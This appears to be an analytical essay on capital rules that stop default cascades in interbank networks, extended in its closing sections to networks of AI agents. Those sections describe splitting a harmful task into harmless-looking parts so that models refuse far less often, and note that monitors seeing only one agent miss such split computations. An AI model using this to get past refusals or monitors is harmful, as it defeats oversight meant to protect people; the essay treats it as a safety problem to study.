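Thresholds just above $2.13\,w^{0.468}$ make the network resilient, but a shock of fixed size requires higher ones. Detering and colleagues increased both constants by the same percentage and calculated the smallest increase that contains a given shock. The constants have to rise by 8.39 per cent, to $\alpha = 2.31$ and $\gamma = 0.507$, if a random 1 per cent of banks fail, and by 14.1 per cent if the largest 1 per cent fail.

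The next table applies these constants to banks of three sizes, with thresholds rounded down. A threshold of 7 means the bank survives six debtor failures and fails at the seventh.

| In-weight | Debtors, on average | Threshold at the critical constants | Threshold for a random 1% shock | The same, as a share of debtors | Threshold if the largest 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 6 | 7 | 33% | 8 |
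| 100 | 213 | 18 | 23 | 11% | 28 |
| 1,000 | 2,129 | 54 | 76 | 3.6% | 97 |

As a rule of thumb, the threshold for a random 1 per cent shock is about 1.6 times the square root of the number of debtors. The two larger banks are only illustrative, since Cont and colleagues found no institution with more than 62 debtors in November 2008. With these constants, a bank with 62 debtors would need a threshold of 12.

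Protecting against the failure of the largest banks takes surprisingly little extra capital. The biggest bank in the table needs to withstand 96 failures among its debtors rather than 75, even though the shock now removes the most connected banks in the system. The increase is small partly because thresholds that grow with size already help stop hubs from bringing each other down.

### Why a large bank needs a smaller share

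The derivation explains why the bank with 2,129 debtors has to survive the failure of fewer than 4 per cent of them, while the bank with 21 has to survive the failure of nearly a third. Under the worst arrangement, the banks with an in-weight above $w$ have a total out-weight of $C w^{\gamma_c-1}$ per bank in the network. Multiplying this by $w$ shows that a lender with in-weight $w$ has on average $C w^{\gamma_c}$ debtors at least as large as itself. With minimum weights of 1, this number is exactly the critical threshold $\alpha_c w^{\gamma_c}$.

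In effect, the rule requires a large bank to be able to survive the failure of all its debtors that are as large as it is or larger. If a cascade brought down every bank above a certain size, the next largest bank would lose all its larger debtors but, after a small initial shock, very few of its smaller ones. If it survived, so would the bank below it, for the same reason, and the failures could not spread from the hubs to the rest of the system.

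With the Brazilian constants, the expected number of debtors at least as large as the bank itself is about 6 for the bank with 21 debtors, 18 for the bank with 213, and 54 for the bank with 2,129. The number rises with the bank's size because a bigger bank has more debtors of every kind, but it falls as a share of the bank's debtors because there are fewer banks bigger than itself.

Requiring every bank to withstand the loss of the same fixed share of its debtors would also stop the cascade, but large banks would need much higher thresholds. If the share were a third, as it is for the smallest bank in the table, the largest would need a threshold of about 700 instead of 76.

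The principle also explains why the rule can ignore a bank's lenders. A bank with few debtors and thousands of lenders would do great damage if it failed, but its required threshold is low because a cascade will seldom reach it through so few debtors. If the initial shock hits such a bank directly, its lenders' thresholds have to contain the damage. Cont and colleagues instead argue from their data for extra capital at the institutions whose failure would cause the largest losses, along with limits on concentrated exposures. They find this more effective than raising capital ratios for everyone. They measure the expected loss from one institution's failure in a crisis, while the theorem concerns whether a small shock can grow into a large one. Extra capital at a dangerous bank makes its failure less likely, but only its lenders' capital can limit the damage after it fails.

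### From thresholds to money

A regulator has to express a threshold of 7 as a capital requirement. Because a bank's loans differ in size, that requirement must be large enough for the bank to survive the failure of any six borrowers.

Under the cautious capital rule in Proposition 3.13, a bank with threshold $\tau$ must have more capital than the sum of its $\tau - 1$ largest exposures. It then survives the failure of any $\tau - 1$ debtors, so the threshold theorem applies directly.

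Suppose a bank has lent 126 to 21 other banks. Its six largest loans are 30, 16, 12, 10, 8 and 5, and the other fifteen are 3 each. Its required threshold is 7, so its capital must exceed the sum of the six largest loans, which is 81, or nearly two thirds of the total it has lent.

This is usually too much, because it prepares every bank for the unlikely event that its failed debtors are its largest ones. Theorem 3.15 allows a lower requirement: a bank's capital must be at least the threshold times its average exposure, and also more than its largest single exposure. In the example, the threshold is 7 and the average loan is 6, so the bank needs 7 × 6 = 42, which is more than its largest loan of 30. If its largest loan were 50 and the average were still 6, it would need more than 50.

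With capital of 42, the bank no longer has a guaranteed threshold of 7. If the borrowers of 30 and 16 both fail, it loses 46 and fails too. The lower capital requirement can still protect the system because not every bank's threshold matters. The proof of the threshold theorem shows that only the thresholds of large banks decide whether the network is resilient, as long as every bank can survive the loss of its largest debtor. A large bank needs a high threshold, and the total loss on dozens of failed loans is usually close to their number times the average loss per loan. Small banks may fail earlier than their nominal thresholds suggest, but those failures do not contribute to a cascade.

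This argument needs loan sizes to be regular enough for their averages to settle. Independent loans meet this mild condition if their sizes have a finite moment of order slightly above one and the averages settle at a similar rate for all banks. A power law with an exponent of about 2.53, which Cont and colleagues estimated for the Brazilian loans, has infinite variance but still meets the condition. Loan sizes can also differ between banks. In the Brazilian data, banks with more debtors tend to make larger loans, and the formula allows for this because each bank uses its own average.

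The two special cases carry over with one change. When $\gamma_c$ is negative, capital above the largest single exposure is still enough. When $\gamma_c$ is zero, a constant threshold no longer works with average exposures, because the law of averages applies only when many loans fail. The threshold must instead grow at least as fast as some small positive power of the in-weight.

Under the cheaper rule, a bank needs less capital for the same total lending if it spreads its loans over more borrowers. The average exposure is total lending divided by the number of borrowers, so the required capital as a share of total interbank lending, shown as a percentage in the table, is the threshold divided by the number of borrowers. A bank that lends 1,000 in equal amounts to 21 borrowers needs capital of about 330, and if it lends the same total to 213 borrowers it needs about 110. A bank can calculate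 its requirement from its own loan book and the two constants, which a regulator would have to publish.

Cont and colleagues report that most Brazilian institutions had enough core capital to cover all their interbank exposures, which more than satisfies either version of the rule. The exceptions varied by date. In September 2008, no exposure exceeded 69 per cent of the lender's capital, so the network had no contagious links. Two months later, one institution had an exposure six times its capital.

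### Testing the rule in simulations

Detering and colleagues tested both translations on the networks from their earlier simulation with random loan sizes. Some of those networks had collapsed when capital was just above the largest loan. The researchers kept the links and loans the same and changed only the capital, using the constants that include the margin for a 1 per cent shock.

| Capital rule | Highest share of banks failed, including the initial 1% | Total capital |
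|---|---|---|
| More than the $\tau - 1$ largest exposures | 1.33% | 100% |
| At least $\tau$ times the average exposure, and more than the largest | 2.33% | about 61% |

None of the simulated networks collapsed under either rule. In a network of 300 banks where three fail at first, the highest shares of failed banks would correspond to seven failures in total under the cheaper rule and four under the other. The cheaper rule allows slightly more failures but requires almost two fifths less capital, and it looks like the better choice for most purposes. The saving depends on how much a bank's loans vary in size. If they were all the same size, the two rules would require almost the same capital.

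Detering and colleagues separately tested the critical constants in a model with thresholds but no money. They simulated 10,000 networks of a million banks each, raising or lowering both constants in small steps while keeping the links fixed. In each network, the final damage dropped abruptly at some point, from a collapse of most of the system to little more than the initial 1 per cent. At that point, whether most of the system collapsed depended on whether one particular bank failed. The drop occurred most often when the constants were about 7.6 per cent above their critical values, close to the 8.39 per cent that the theory gives for an infinite network.

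Smaller networks need less capital. With up to 10,000 banks, the critical constants contained a 1 per cent shock with no added margin. With up to 2,000 banks, constants 20 per cent below the critical values mostly contained it too, which would lower the thresholds for the two smaller banks in the table from 6 and 18 to 4 and 9.

The formula for $w^*$ suggests why. With the critical thresholds, only hubs with in-weights above about 5,800 are in danger of failing with average luck just after a random 1 per cent of banks has failed. The theoretical distribution includes such hubs, but they occur only about once in 18,000 banks, so most networks of a few thousand are too small to contain one.

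This is somewhat reassuring for a regulator with a few thousand banks, but it does not justify setting thresholds below the critical values. The result for each smaller network size is an average over 100,000 simulations, and an average close to 1 per cent can include an occasional collapse. If one network in a thousand lost 80 per cent of its banks, the average would rise by only 0.08 percentage points.

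## How local is the rule, and what does it assume?

A bank can find the number of its borrowers, its average loan and its largest loan in its own books, but it can't find $\alpha_c$ and $\gamma_c$ there because they depend on how links are distributed over the whole system. The regulator must estimate these two values before publishing them.

To fit the exponents and the minimum weights, the regulator needs only the number of borrowers and lenders each bank has, not the full table of loans. For a thousand banks, that means 2,000 numbers instead of 999,000. The regulator can also convert the number of borrowers to in-weights for the banks. With the Brazilian figures and the margin for a random 1 per cent shock, it would announce two numbers, 1.57 and 0.507. Each bank would then raise its number of borrowers to the power 0.507, multiply by 1.57 and round down, which gives a threshold of 7 for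 21 borrowers and 23 for 213. The calculation is local, but it depends on data from the whole system, so gaps in the regulator's data can cause errors in every bank's requirement.

### A bank's own choices and everyone else's

Detering and colleagues consider this arrangement fair because a bank's charge depends on its own business decisions and no competitor can raise it. In a large system, a single bank indeed cannot raise another's charge. This is less certain in a system of 125 institutions, where the fitted exponents depend on a few large banks and one of those might shift them. The claim is wrong when many banks change their behaviour at once, as a short calculation with the critical Brazilian constants shows.

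If one bank doubles its number of borrowers and halves each loan, its threshold rises by a factor of $2^{0.468}$, or 1.38. Its average loan halves, so it needs 31 per cent less capital, unless its largest loan sets the requirement. If every bank does the same, all in-weights double, including the minimum. Since $\alpha_c$ contains the factor $(w^-_{\min})^{1-\gamma_c}$, it rises by a factor of $2^{0.532}$, or 1.45. Each threshold therefore rises by a factor of 1.38 × 1.45 = 2, which cancels the saving. A bank that had kept its old loan book would need 45 per cent more capital because the others changed theirs. If the regulator failed to update $\alpha_c$, thresholds would be 31 per cent below the critical level.

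The rule rewards banks for spreading their loans, so we should expect them to do so. Detering and colleagues rely on evidence that the distribution of links changes little over time. Alter, Craig and Raupach (2015), in *Centrality-based capital allocations*, found the German interbank market similarly stable between 2005 and 2011. But this formula was not in force then, so banks could not use it to save capital by adding borrowers. Alter and colleagues warn that banks will adjust their place in the network to any new capital rule, so the distribution of links may not stay stable once requirements are based on it.

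### What the other assumptions exclude

The theorem describes a system that grows without limit while the average weights settle at finite values. This excludes an institution that borrows from a fixed share of all banks, however many there are. A clearing house that stands between buyer and seller in every trade might come close to being such an institution. Its failure would count as one among thousands, but it would directly hit a fixed share of the system.

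The rule assumes that the initial shock is small, but it doesn't have to be random. The definition of resilience covers any choice of initial failures, including the most connected banks or a group that fails for a common reason. However, the rule also assumes that the shock leaves the capital of the other banks untouched, which is not true of a slump in house prices. If a slump ruins one bank in a thousand and also costs every survivor a third of its capital, the survivors enter the cascade with less than the rule requires. Forced sales have the same effect, because a failing bank that dumps its assets lowers the value of similar assets at banks that never lent to it. To cover such events, banks would need enough extra capital to still meet the requirement after the common loss.

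The result assumes that, given the weights, links form independently. Real banks may instead lend mostly within a region or a group. In an artificial example of such clustering, 10,000 banks are arranged in a circle and each lends to the 21 banks before it. Every bank then has 21 borrowers and 21 lenders, so a regulator who saw only these counts would find no hubs and conclude that a threshold of 2 was enough. But even if every bank has a threshold of 7, the failure of seven adjacent banks brings down the whole circle, because the next bank has lost seven borrowers and fails, the one after that has lost eight, and so on. In a random network with the same counts, seven failures would almost certainly cause no others.

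The model assumes that the size of a loan can depend on the lender but not on the borrower. Detering and colleagues concede that this assumption is open to criticism where a few large banks form the core of the market, since loans to those banks may be larger than others. For example, the bank with 213 borrowers lends to about 18 banks that are at least as large as itself. Under the cheaper capital rule, it holds enough capital to absorb the loss of 23 average loans. If its loans to those 18 banks are three times the average size, it loses the equivalent of 54 average loans when they all fail. The cautious rule does not have this weakness, because it covers the bank's 22 largest loans, whoever the borrowers are. A regulator who suspects that larger borrowers receive larger loans therefore has a reason to choose the cautious rule despite its higher cost.

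### Margins for shocks of a realistic size

For a shock of fixed size, the required margin depends on which banks fail. The table gives the margins that Detering and colleagues calculated for the Brazilian exponents. It also gives the share of the system's out-weight that fails at the start, which follows from the power law, and the resulting threshold for a bank with 213 borrowers.

| Initial failures | Share of out-weight that fails | Margin on both constants | Threshold with 213 borrowers |
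|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing shock | 0% | 0% | 18 |
| Random 1% of banks | 1% | 8.39% | 23 |
| Largest 0.1% | 3.9% | 4.09% | 20 |
| Largest 0.5% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 25 |
| Largest 1% | 11.5% | 14.1% | 28 |

The failure of the largest 0.1 per cent of banks removes almost four times as much out-weight as the failure of a random 1 per cent, but requires only half the margin. This is probably because the critical thresholds already allow each bank to survive losing all the borrowers larger than itself, which is the loss that a shock to the largest banks causes. A random shock also removes smaller borrowers, whose failure those thresholds do not cover.

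In the simulations, networks of up to 10,000 banks needed no margin against a random 1 per cent shock. Detering and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that a random shock tends to miss the few very large banks, so a margin may still be needed against a shock that starts with those banks.

### A guarantee that needs no statistics

A different rule avoids the constants and the random graph altogether. It applies where exposures are mutual, so that whenever one node depends on another, the dependence also runs the other way. Require that a node fail only when more than half of its neighbours have failed. The number of new failures then cannot exceed $L$, the total number of links that the initial failures have. The proof counts the boundary, meaning the links that join a failed node to a healthy one:

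1. At the start, the boundary has at most $L$ links.
2. A node that fails has $a$ failed neighbours and $b$ healthy ones, with $a > b$. Its failure takes $a$ links out of the boundary and adds $b$, so the boundary shrinks by at least one link.
3. The boundary cannot have fewer than zero links, so at most $L$ nodes can fail after the initial ones.

This holds for every network, whatever its size, with certainty rather than high probability. Morris (2000) proved the corresponding result for people who copy their neighbours in *Contagion*. In an infinite population where each person has a limited number of neighbours, a behaviour that starts in a finite group cannot reach everyone if people adopt it only once more than half of their neighbours have. A threshold of exactly half is not enough in general, because on a line where everyone has two neighbours, one failed neighbour is half, and a single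 failure would spread along the line for ever.

This requires a much larger buffer. A node with 213 counterparties must survive until the 107th of them fails, compared with the 23rd under the formula with its margin for a random 1 per cent shock. If all the exposures are the same size, the buffer has to cover about half of their total instead of 11 per cent. For a node with 2,129 counterparties, the thresholds are 1,065 and 76 failures.

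The bound is also loose, since it permits 213 more failures after one node with 213 links fails. A stricter threshold tightens it considerably. If nodes fail only when at least two thirds of their neighbours have failed, each new failure with $d$ links shrinks the boundary by at least $d/3$, so the new failures have at most $3L$ links in total. In a network where every node has 213 links, one initial failure can then cause at most three others, but each node has to withstand 141 failed neighbours.

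The argument fails when loans run in only one direction, as interbank loans often do. In the circle of 10,000 banks, even a threshold of 21, at which a bank survives until its last borrower has failed, would not stop failures from spreading. After 21 adjacent failures, the next bank has lost every borrower and fails, and then the one after it fails for the same reason. Morris calls symmetry "a substantive assumption" that many of his results need.

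Knowing the exact arrangement of links can sometimes allow a lower threshold. On an infinite square grid where each node has four neighbours, Morris finds that a finite group of failures can spread everywhere only if one failed neighbour is enough to bring a node down. A threshold of 2 is therefore safe, although the majority rule requires 3. If the four diagonal neighbours are added, failures can spread everywhere when three failed neighbours out of eight are enough to bring a node down, so the safe threshold is 4, while the majority rule requires 5. These reductions are modest, and they depend on knowing that the network is a grid.

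### What does global knowledge buy?

For real banks, the best evidence here comes from Germany, where Alter and colleagues used the Bundesbank's register of large loans to model 1,764 banks as they stood in early 2011. In each simulation, losses on loans outside the interbank market first erode the capital of many banks at once, and the banks that fail then pass losses to their lenders. Keeping total capital fixed, the researchers started from an allocation based on each bank's own portfolio risk and moved part of the capital towards banks that scored highly on a measure of their position in the network. For each measure, they looked for the amount to move that would reduce expected bankruptcy costs the most.

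| Measure used to move capital | Information it needs | Reduction in expected costs |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector centrality | Complete network | 14.6% |
| Closeness | Complete network | 10.7% |
| Number of lenders | The bank's own books | 9.6% |
| Total interbank debt | The bank's own books | 9.1% |
| Number of borrowers | The bank's own books | 1.3% |

A bank has high eigenvector centrality if it owes money to lenders that themselves have high centrality. It has high closeness if short chains of loans connect it to many banks that its failure could reach. With the best measure, moving 12 per cent of the capital lowered expected costs from about 1.01 billion euros to 0.86 billion. Counting each bank's lenders achieved about two thirds of that reduction, so in this system using the full network of loans lowered expected costs by roughly another 50 million euros.

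Basing capital on the number of borrowers achieved almost nothing in the German study, which is awkward for the theorem because its formula depends on that count. But the theorem aims to stop cascades, while the German reallocation aims to protect the banks whose failure would cost most. More banks failed than under the original allocation, even after contagion had run its course, but their failures cost less. If every bank were equally important, the reallocation might look worse than the original. The original allocation also already charged banks for the risk of their interbank loans, so an extra charge based on borrowers had less left to correct. The study suggests that a regulator who cares about costs should also consider how many lenders a bank has, which the formula ignores and the bank can count for itself. It does not show that the threshold formula fails to stop cascades.

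Global knowledge may matter more in a fragile system. In *Reverse stress testing interbank networks*, Grigat and Caccioli (2017) fixed a loss for each of 44 large European banks and calculated the smallest shock that would produce it, whereas the usual stress test starts with a shock and calculates the loss. In their model, a bank passes on losses before it fails, because its lenders write down their loans as its capital shrinks. These losses grow from round to round when the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that lists each loan as a share of the lender's capital is above 1, and fade when it is below 1.

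Calculating the smallest damaging shock shows which banks it must hit hardest. Grigat and Caccioli raised total capital by 5 per cent and compared two ways of distributing it, either in proportion to the shock each bank receives in this worst case or as an equal percentage increase for every bank. The two worked about equally well when the eigenvalue was below 1, but targeting reduced losses significantly more when it was above 1. The comparison is somewhat biased towards targeting, because they measured losses in the same scenario they had used to allocate the capital. They also knew only each bank's total interbank lending and borrowing, so they estimated the individual loans with an algorithm, which produced a network where every bank lends to every other.

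A local rule can keep the eigenvalue below 1. The eigenvalue cannot exceed the highest ratio of interbank lending to capital at any bank, provided that the share of value a loan loses is no larger than the share of capital its borrower has lost. Under that condition, losses fade if every bank lends less to other banks than it has in capital, and this limit can be checked without seeing the whole network. The requirement is expensive, but most of the Brazilian institutions in Cont and colleagues' data already met it.

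### The limit already in force

Bank regulation has included a local limit on exposures for years. As of August 2026, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Large exposures* standard limits a bank's exposure to any one counterparty to 25 per cent of its Tier 1 capital, the core capital that absorbs losses while the bank stays in business. The limit is 15 per cent between two global systemically important banks. Banks must report exposures of 10 per cent or more to their supervisor. Exposures to governments are exempt. The standard's stated purpose is to let a bank survive the sudden failure of any single counterparty, and the Committee also expects the limit to reduce contagion between the largest banks.

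In the theorem's terms, this does slightly more than rule out contagious links. A bank whose exposures are all at the 25 per cent limit survives three complete losses and fails at the fourth, so every bank with its full capital has a threshold of at least 4. At a 15 per cent limit, the threshold is at least 7. A heavy-tailed network requires thresholds that rise with the number of borrowers, but these guaranteed thresholds do not. To guarantee a threshold of 23 by limiting single exposures, a bank with 213 borrowers would have to keep each exposure below about 4.5 per cent of its capital. Many of its loans will be that small anyway, but the standard does not require them to be.

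The Basel standard requires more than the theorem does in one respect. A bank must treat several counterparties as one, and apply the limit to the whole group, if the failure of one would probably bring down the others, for example because one controls another or earns half its income from it. Banks must look for such economic ties whenever an exposure exceeds 5 per cent of Tier 1 capital, and their own loan books will not contain this information.

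## Do networks that are safe apart stay safe when connected?

In the random network behind the capital formula, two banks with large weights are likely to be linked wherever they are. Real banks, however, lend more within their own country, and a company's agents presumably work mostly with one another. *Financial Contagion in a Generalized Stochastic Block Model* (Detering, Meyer-Brandis and colleagues, 2019) models such groups by giving each bank a type. Banks of the same type form a block, which can represent a country or, in the case of agents, a company that runs its own.

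Each bank now has a separate in-weight and out-weight for every type of counterparty and every size of loan. If borrower $i$ has type $\alpha$ and lender $j$ has type $\beta$, a loan of size $r$ links them with probability

$$p^{\,r}_{i,j} = w_i^{+,r,\beta}\; w_j^{-,r,\alpha} / n,$$

with a cap to keep the probabilities valid. Both the chance of a link and the size of the exposure can therefore depend on who is at each end. The single equation for the failed out-weight $z$ becomes a system of equations, one for each combination of loan size, lender type and borrower type. With two types and two loan sizes there are eight. The cascade ends only when all of them balance at once, because losses from one block can restart failures in another where they had died down.

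The harm now also depends on where the shock hits. If a fragile block and a resilient block have no links between them, a shock that hits only the resilient block does little harm.

### A fragile block next to a resilient one

In Detering and colleagues' first example, two blocks have the same number of banks and every loan has size 1. Banks in block 1 have capital of 1, so each of their loans is a contagious link. Each of these banks has an average of four debtors within the block, which makes block 1 very fragile. Banks in block 2 have capital of 2 and no contagious links, so block 2 is resilient by itself.

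Three weights set the number of links. On average, a bank in block 1 has $w_1^2$ debtors in its own block, a bank in block 2 has $w_2^2$ in its own block, and a bank in either block has $w_3^2/2$ in the other. The table shows the result when a random 1 per cent of all banks fail. The totals come from the paper, and the shares for each block follow from its equations.

| Case | Debtors inside block 2 | Debtors in the other block | Block 1 failed | Block 2 failed | All banks failed |
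|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 1 | 2 | 99.6% | 76.4% | 87.98% |
| (b) | 4 | 0.28 | 98.5% | 90.0% | 94.25% |
| (c) | 4 | 0.07 | 98% | 2% | 50.02% |

The paper gives $w_3 = 1/2$ for case (c), which would mean an average of 0.125 debtors in the other block per bank. With that value, the equations give final damage of about 93 per cent, not the reported 50.02 per cent. The reported figure fits $w_3 = 3/8$, so the table uses that. The difference matters because the tipping point for this shock lies between the two cases, and most of block 2 fails once banks average more than about 0.12 debtors in the other block, or just under one for every eight banks.

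By itself, block 2 in cases (b) and (c) can contain any random shock that ruins less than about 4 per cent of its banks. But nearly all of block 1 fails. A block 2 bank that has lost one loan to block 1 has only 1 unit of capital left, which makes all its domestic loans contagious links. If enough banks are in this position, block 2 collapses.

The shock can also start in block 2. If banks in each block lend to the other, a few failures in block 2 can set off the collapse of block 1, and the losses then spread back to block 2. Detering and colleagues conclude that a block can stay resilient only if it has no links to a non-resilient one. However, their argument concerns lending in one direction. If block 2 borrows from block 1 but lends nothing to it, failures in block 1 cannot hurt block 2.

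A regulator may also not need to ban links to a fragile neighbour completely. Block 2 is non-resilient in all three cases, because a fixed share of its banks fails however small the initial shock. That share is about 90 per cent in case (b) but only about 0.3 per cent in case (c). Limiting the links can keep the damage small, although it cannot restore resilience in the strict sense.

In simulations of networks of 100 to 10,000 banks, most results were close to the predicted totals for networks of a few thousand banks or more. Results for smaller networks sometimes differed from the predictions. In case (b), for instance, some networks of fewer than 1,000 banks lost only about 55 per cent.

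### Two resilient blocks and a fragile whole

Detering and colleagues also state that two blocks that are each resilient can become non-resilient once connected. They give no example, but a simple one has two blocks of equal size in which every loan is a contagious link. A bank that fails brings down, on average, 0.8 other banks in its own block and 0.4 in the other.

Without the cross-border loans, a small cascade dies out in either block, so each regulator could have correctly certified its own block as safe. Once the loans connect the blocks, each failure causes 1.2 further failures on average, and even a vanishingly small shock brings down about 31 per cent of all banks.

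More generally, suppose that each failure causes $a$ further failures at home in block 1 and $b$ in block 2, and that it causes $c$ or $d$ failures across the border, depending on the direction. When all spread is through contagious links, the joint system is resilient if $a$ and $b$ are below 1 and

$$(1-a)(1-b) > cd.$$

In the example, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.16. The closer each block is to its own limit, the fewer links it can safely have to the other. With $a$ and $b$ at 0.8, each failure must cause fewer than 0.2 failures in the other block.

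The regulators went wrong by counting only domestic loans, although each bank's books also list its foreign ones. A local rule would still make this joint system resilient if it required each bank to hold more capital than its largest exposure, at home or abroad.

### A stricter rule inside and a cap between blocks

Regulators who can only certify their own blocks need a requirement that leaves room for losses from outside. The second example provides one for any fixed number of blocks, $T$, when all loans have the same size. For each block, it considers

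$$A(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,W^+W^-\;\mathbb{P}(\text{Poisson}(W^- z) = C-1)\,\big],$$

where $C$ is a bank's capital, the weights are those for links inside the block, and banks in other blocks count as zero. A bank with $C-1$ failed debtors will fail at the next one, so $A(z)$ measures how much further failed out-weight one more unit causes at home. It is the slope of the block's own curve.

The block is resilient by itself if this slope stays below 1 by some margin when $z$ is small. The example requires the stronger condition that the slope approach 0 as $z$ shrinks, so that a very small cascade causes almost no further failures within the block.

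The second condition is a cap on links between blocks. For each other block, a bank's in-weight and out-weight may be at most $K$ times its weights for its own block. A cross-border link depends on one bank's out-weight and another's in-weight, so the cap enters as $K^2$, and there are $T-1$ other blocks to consider. The proof shows that the whole system is resilient if the slope inside every block stays below

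$$\frac{1}{1+K^2(T-1)}.$$

This is weaker than the stated condition because the slope does not have to vanish. In the example with 0.8 failures in the same block and 0.4 in the other, $K^2$ is 0.5, and both blocks exceed the limit of 0.67.

| Number of blocks | Limit on the slope, K = 1 | K = 1/2 | K = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

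The extra requirement is negligible for two blocks with few links between them. With a hundred blocks, a cap of one tenth on each pair still halves the slope a block may have, because the cap applies to each neighbour separately and the neighbours' effects add up.

The capital formula for a single network can meet the stricter requirement. With thresholds of $\alpha w^{\gamma_c}$, the slope for small shocks is at most $\alpha_c/\alpha$, so $\alpha$ must be more than $1+K^2(T-1)$ times $\alpha_c$. For ten blocks and $K=1/2$, large banks need 3.25 times the critical threshold.

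Raising the exponent slightly above $\gamma_c$ also works in principle, because the slope then falls to zero as the failed out-weight per bank shrinks, but it falls very slowly. With the Brazilian constants and the margin for a random 1 per cent shock, the earlier approximation for hubs gives a slope below 0.31 only when the failed out-weight per bank is under about one millionth. For shocks of realistic size, a regulator would do better to raise the factor.

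Ritter offers an alternative that doesn't cap cross-border links. Each bank's required capital depends on its exposures to all blocks, with a separate weight for each type of counterparty. The weights describe a stress scenario, so exposures to blocks that the scenario hits hard count for more. Capital must also exceed the largest possible single exposure. If the constant in the formula is at least $1/(1-1/B)$ times its critical value, the rule can limit the final damage from sufficiently small shocks of the chosen kind to $B$ times the initial damage. For $B=2$, the constant must be at least twice its critical value, and for $B=5$, at least 1.25 times. Banks can still calculate their own requirements, but someone has to estimate the links between all the blocks and publish the weights.

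### The same loans to different borrowers

Detering and colleagues' third example shows how much can go wrong when loan size depends on the borrower, which the capital formula for a single network does not allow for. In this example, one third of the banks are core and the rest are peripheral. Every bank has capital of 2 and an average of four debtors, chosen at random from the whole system.

In the first network, loans between two core banks have size 2 and all others have size 1. The second network has the same links, but each loan made by a core bank has size 2 with probability one third, regardless of the borrower. In both networks, core banks make 4/3 loans of size 2 on average, and peripheral banks make none. A regulator who saw only the number and size of each bank's loans could not tell the two networks apart.

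A large loan equals the lender's capital, so it is a contagious link. In the first network, a failed core bank has 4/3 core lenders on average. All of them have made it large loans, so they all fail too. Since 4/3 is more than 1, the failures spread through the core and then to the periphery. In the second network, a failed bank also has 4/3 core lenders on average, but only a third of them have made it a large loan. Each failure therefore causes 4/9 further failures on average, and the cascade dies out.

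The researchers simulated 10,000 networks of 10,000 banks, where each bank failed at the start with probability 0.1 per cent.

| Large loans of core banks go to | Theoretical damage | Simulated damage |
|---|---|---|
| Other core banks | 87.7% | 85.65–89.73% in about 95% of runs, under 3% in the rest |
| Random borrowers | 0.18% | 0.11–0.63%, with an average of 0.20% |

In the first network, large exposures are concentrated on vulnerable banks, so a bank that fails because of one large loan passes the failure on through another. A limit based only on the size of exposures misses this. It must also account for the type of counterparty, which Ritter's weights allow.

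Without information about types, a regulator can still secure both networks by requiring capital of 3, which exceeds the largest loan. But the second network was already resilient with capital of 2, so its banks would hold 50% more capital than they need. Detering and colleagues also note that exposures that depend on the counterparty can make a system more stable. For example, this would happen if vulnerable banks made their large loans only to banks that were unlikely to fail.

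### Agents from different companies

Suppose a company finds in testing that each agent that goes wrong misleads an average of 0.8 other agents. An outbreak inside the company then stops after about five agents for each initial one. Now a hundred such companies connect their agents, and each agent that goes wrong also misleads an average of 0.003 agents at each of the other 99 companies. A company would probably not notice such a weak link to any one partner. But each agent that goes wrong now misleads 0.8 + 99 × 0.003, or about 1.1, other agents on average, so the joint system is fragile.

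Certifying each company's internal limits therefore does not certify the joint system. The companies also have to cap the links between them and leave enough slack within their own networks, or set internal limits that account for outside influence. Existing guidance may not cover this. For example, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) deals only with agents in a single organisation that controls how they are configured and deployed.

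Connected agents can also cause harm without misleading each other, when acts that are harmless separately are dangerous in combination. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a minimal case in which one agent has capability $u_1$, another has $u_2$, and a forbidden result requires both, so the agents can reach it only together. Spera also found that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded tool-use sequences from public benchmarks needed several capabilities at once, though these were ordinary tasks, not harmful ones.

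Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a stronger result about certification. They consider senders, which only send a number, and receivers, which run a dangerous program only if they receive their own secret number. Every agent is safe alone, and a sender and a receiver are dangerous together only if their numbers match. No list of approved agents can permit every safe pair without also permitting a dangerous one. A sender of 1 is safe with a receiver whose secret number is 2, and a sender of 2 is safe with a receiver whose secret number is 1, so all four agents must be on the list. But the list then also permits the dangerous pair in which both numbers are 1.

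A more cautious list can still work against this particular danger if it excludes every agent that would run a dangerous program after some message. Like a strict capital rule, it would reject some safe combinations. Franco and Gershenson show that even such a list is not enough when agents divide a dangerous computation into harmless parts. A monitor that sees only one agent's requests lets that agent's part through, even if it recognises every dangerous program. Monitoring all the agents together could in principle reveal the whole computation, but agents from different companies may not share a monitor.

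Experiments suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Franco and Gershenson cite a study by Kothamasu and colleagues in which models refused 88 to 96 per cent of harmful tasks when they saw the whole task. When separate sessions each received one harmless-looking part, the refusal rate was only 5.5 to 16.6 per cent. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) found a similar effect without an attacker. It tested eight models from three vendors on work that crossed departments, with each agent knowing only its own department's rules. The models violated the organisation's policies in 14 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

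Computer security offers a partial precedent for a solution. Two systems that are each secure can become insecure when connected. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) described a stricter property, called restrictiveness, which limits what a user can infer about sensitive information. Connecting systems that have this property produces a system that also has it. As with the stricter rule for blocks, each part has to satisfy more than it would need to alone. But restrictiveness protects against information leaks and doesn't rule out every harmful combination of actions.

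A cap on cross-company links would do little against such combinations, because the sender and receiver need only one message.

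## What could serve as capital for an AI agent?

The capital formula can apply to agents only if each of its terms has a counterpart among them. These are the closest ones.

| Term | For a bank | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Its losses reach its capital | It acts on a false or malicious input |
| Exposure | A loan that the borrower may not repay | An input it relies on, or authority it has delegated |
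| Buffer | Capital | Whatever lets it receive a bad input without acting on it |
| In-weight | Sets how many borrowers it has | Sets how many sources it relies on |
| Out-weight | Sets how many lenders it has | Sets how many agents rely on it |

Between agents, an arrow runs from the sender of a message to the agent that relies on the message. Delegation adds an arrow from the delegate back to the agent that gave it authority, because that agent suffers if the delegate misuses the authority. A coordinating agent usually instructs its workers and also relies on their results, so exposures between agents are often mutual. Mutual exposure is the condition under which the majority rule gives a guarantee without any statistics.

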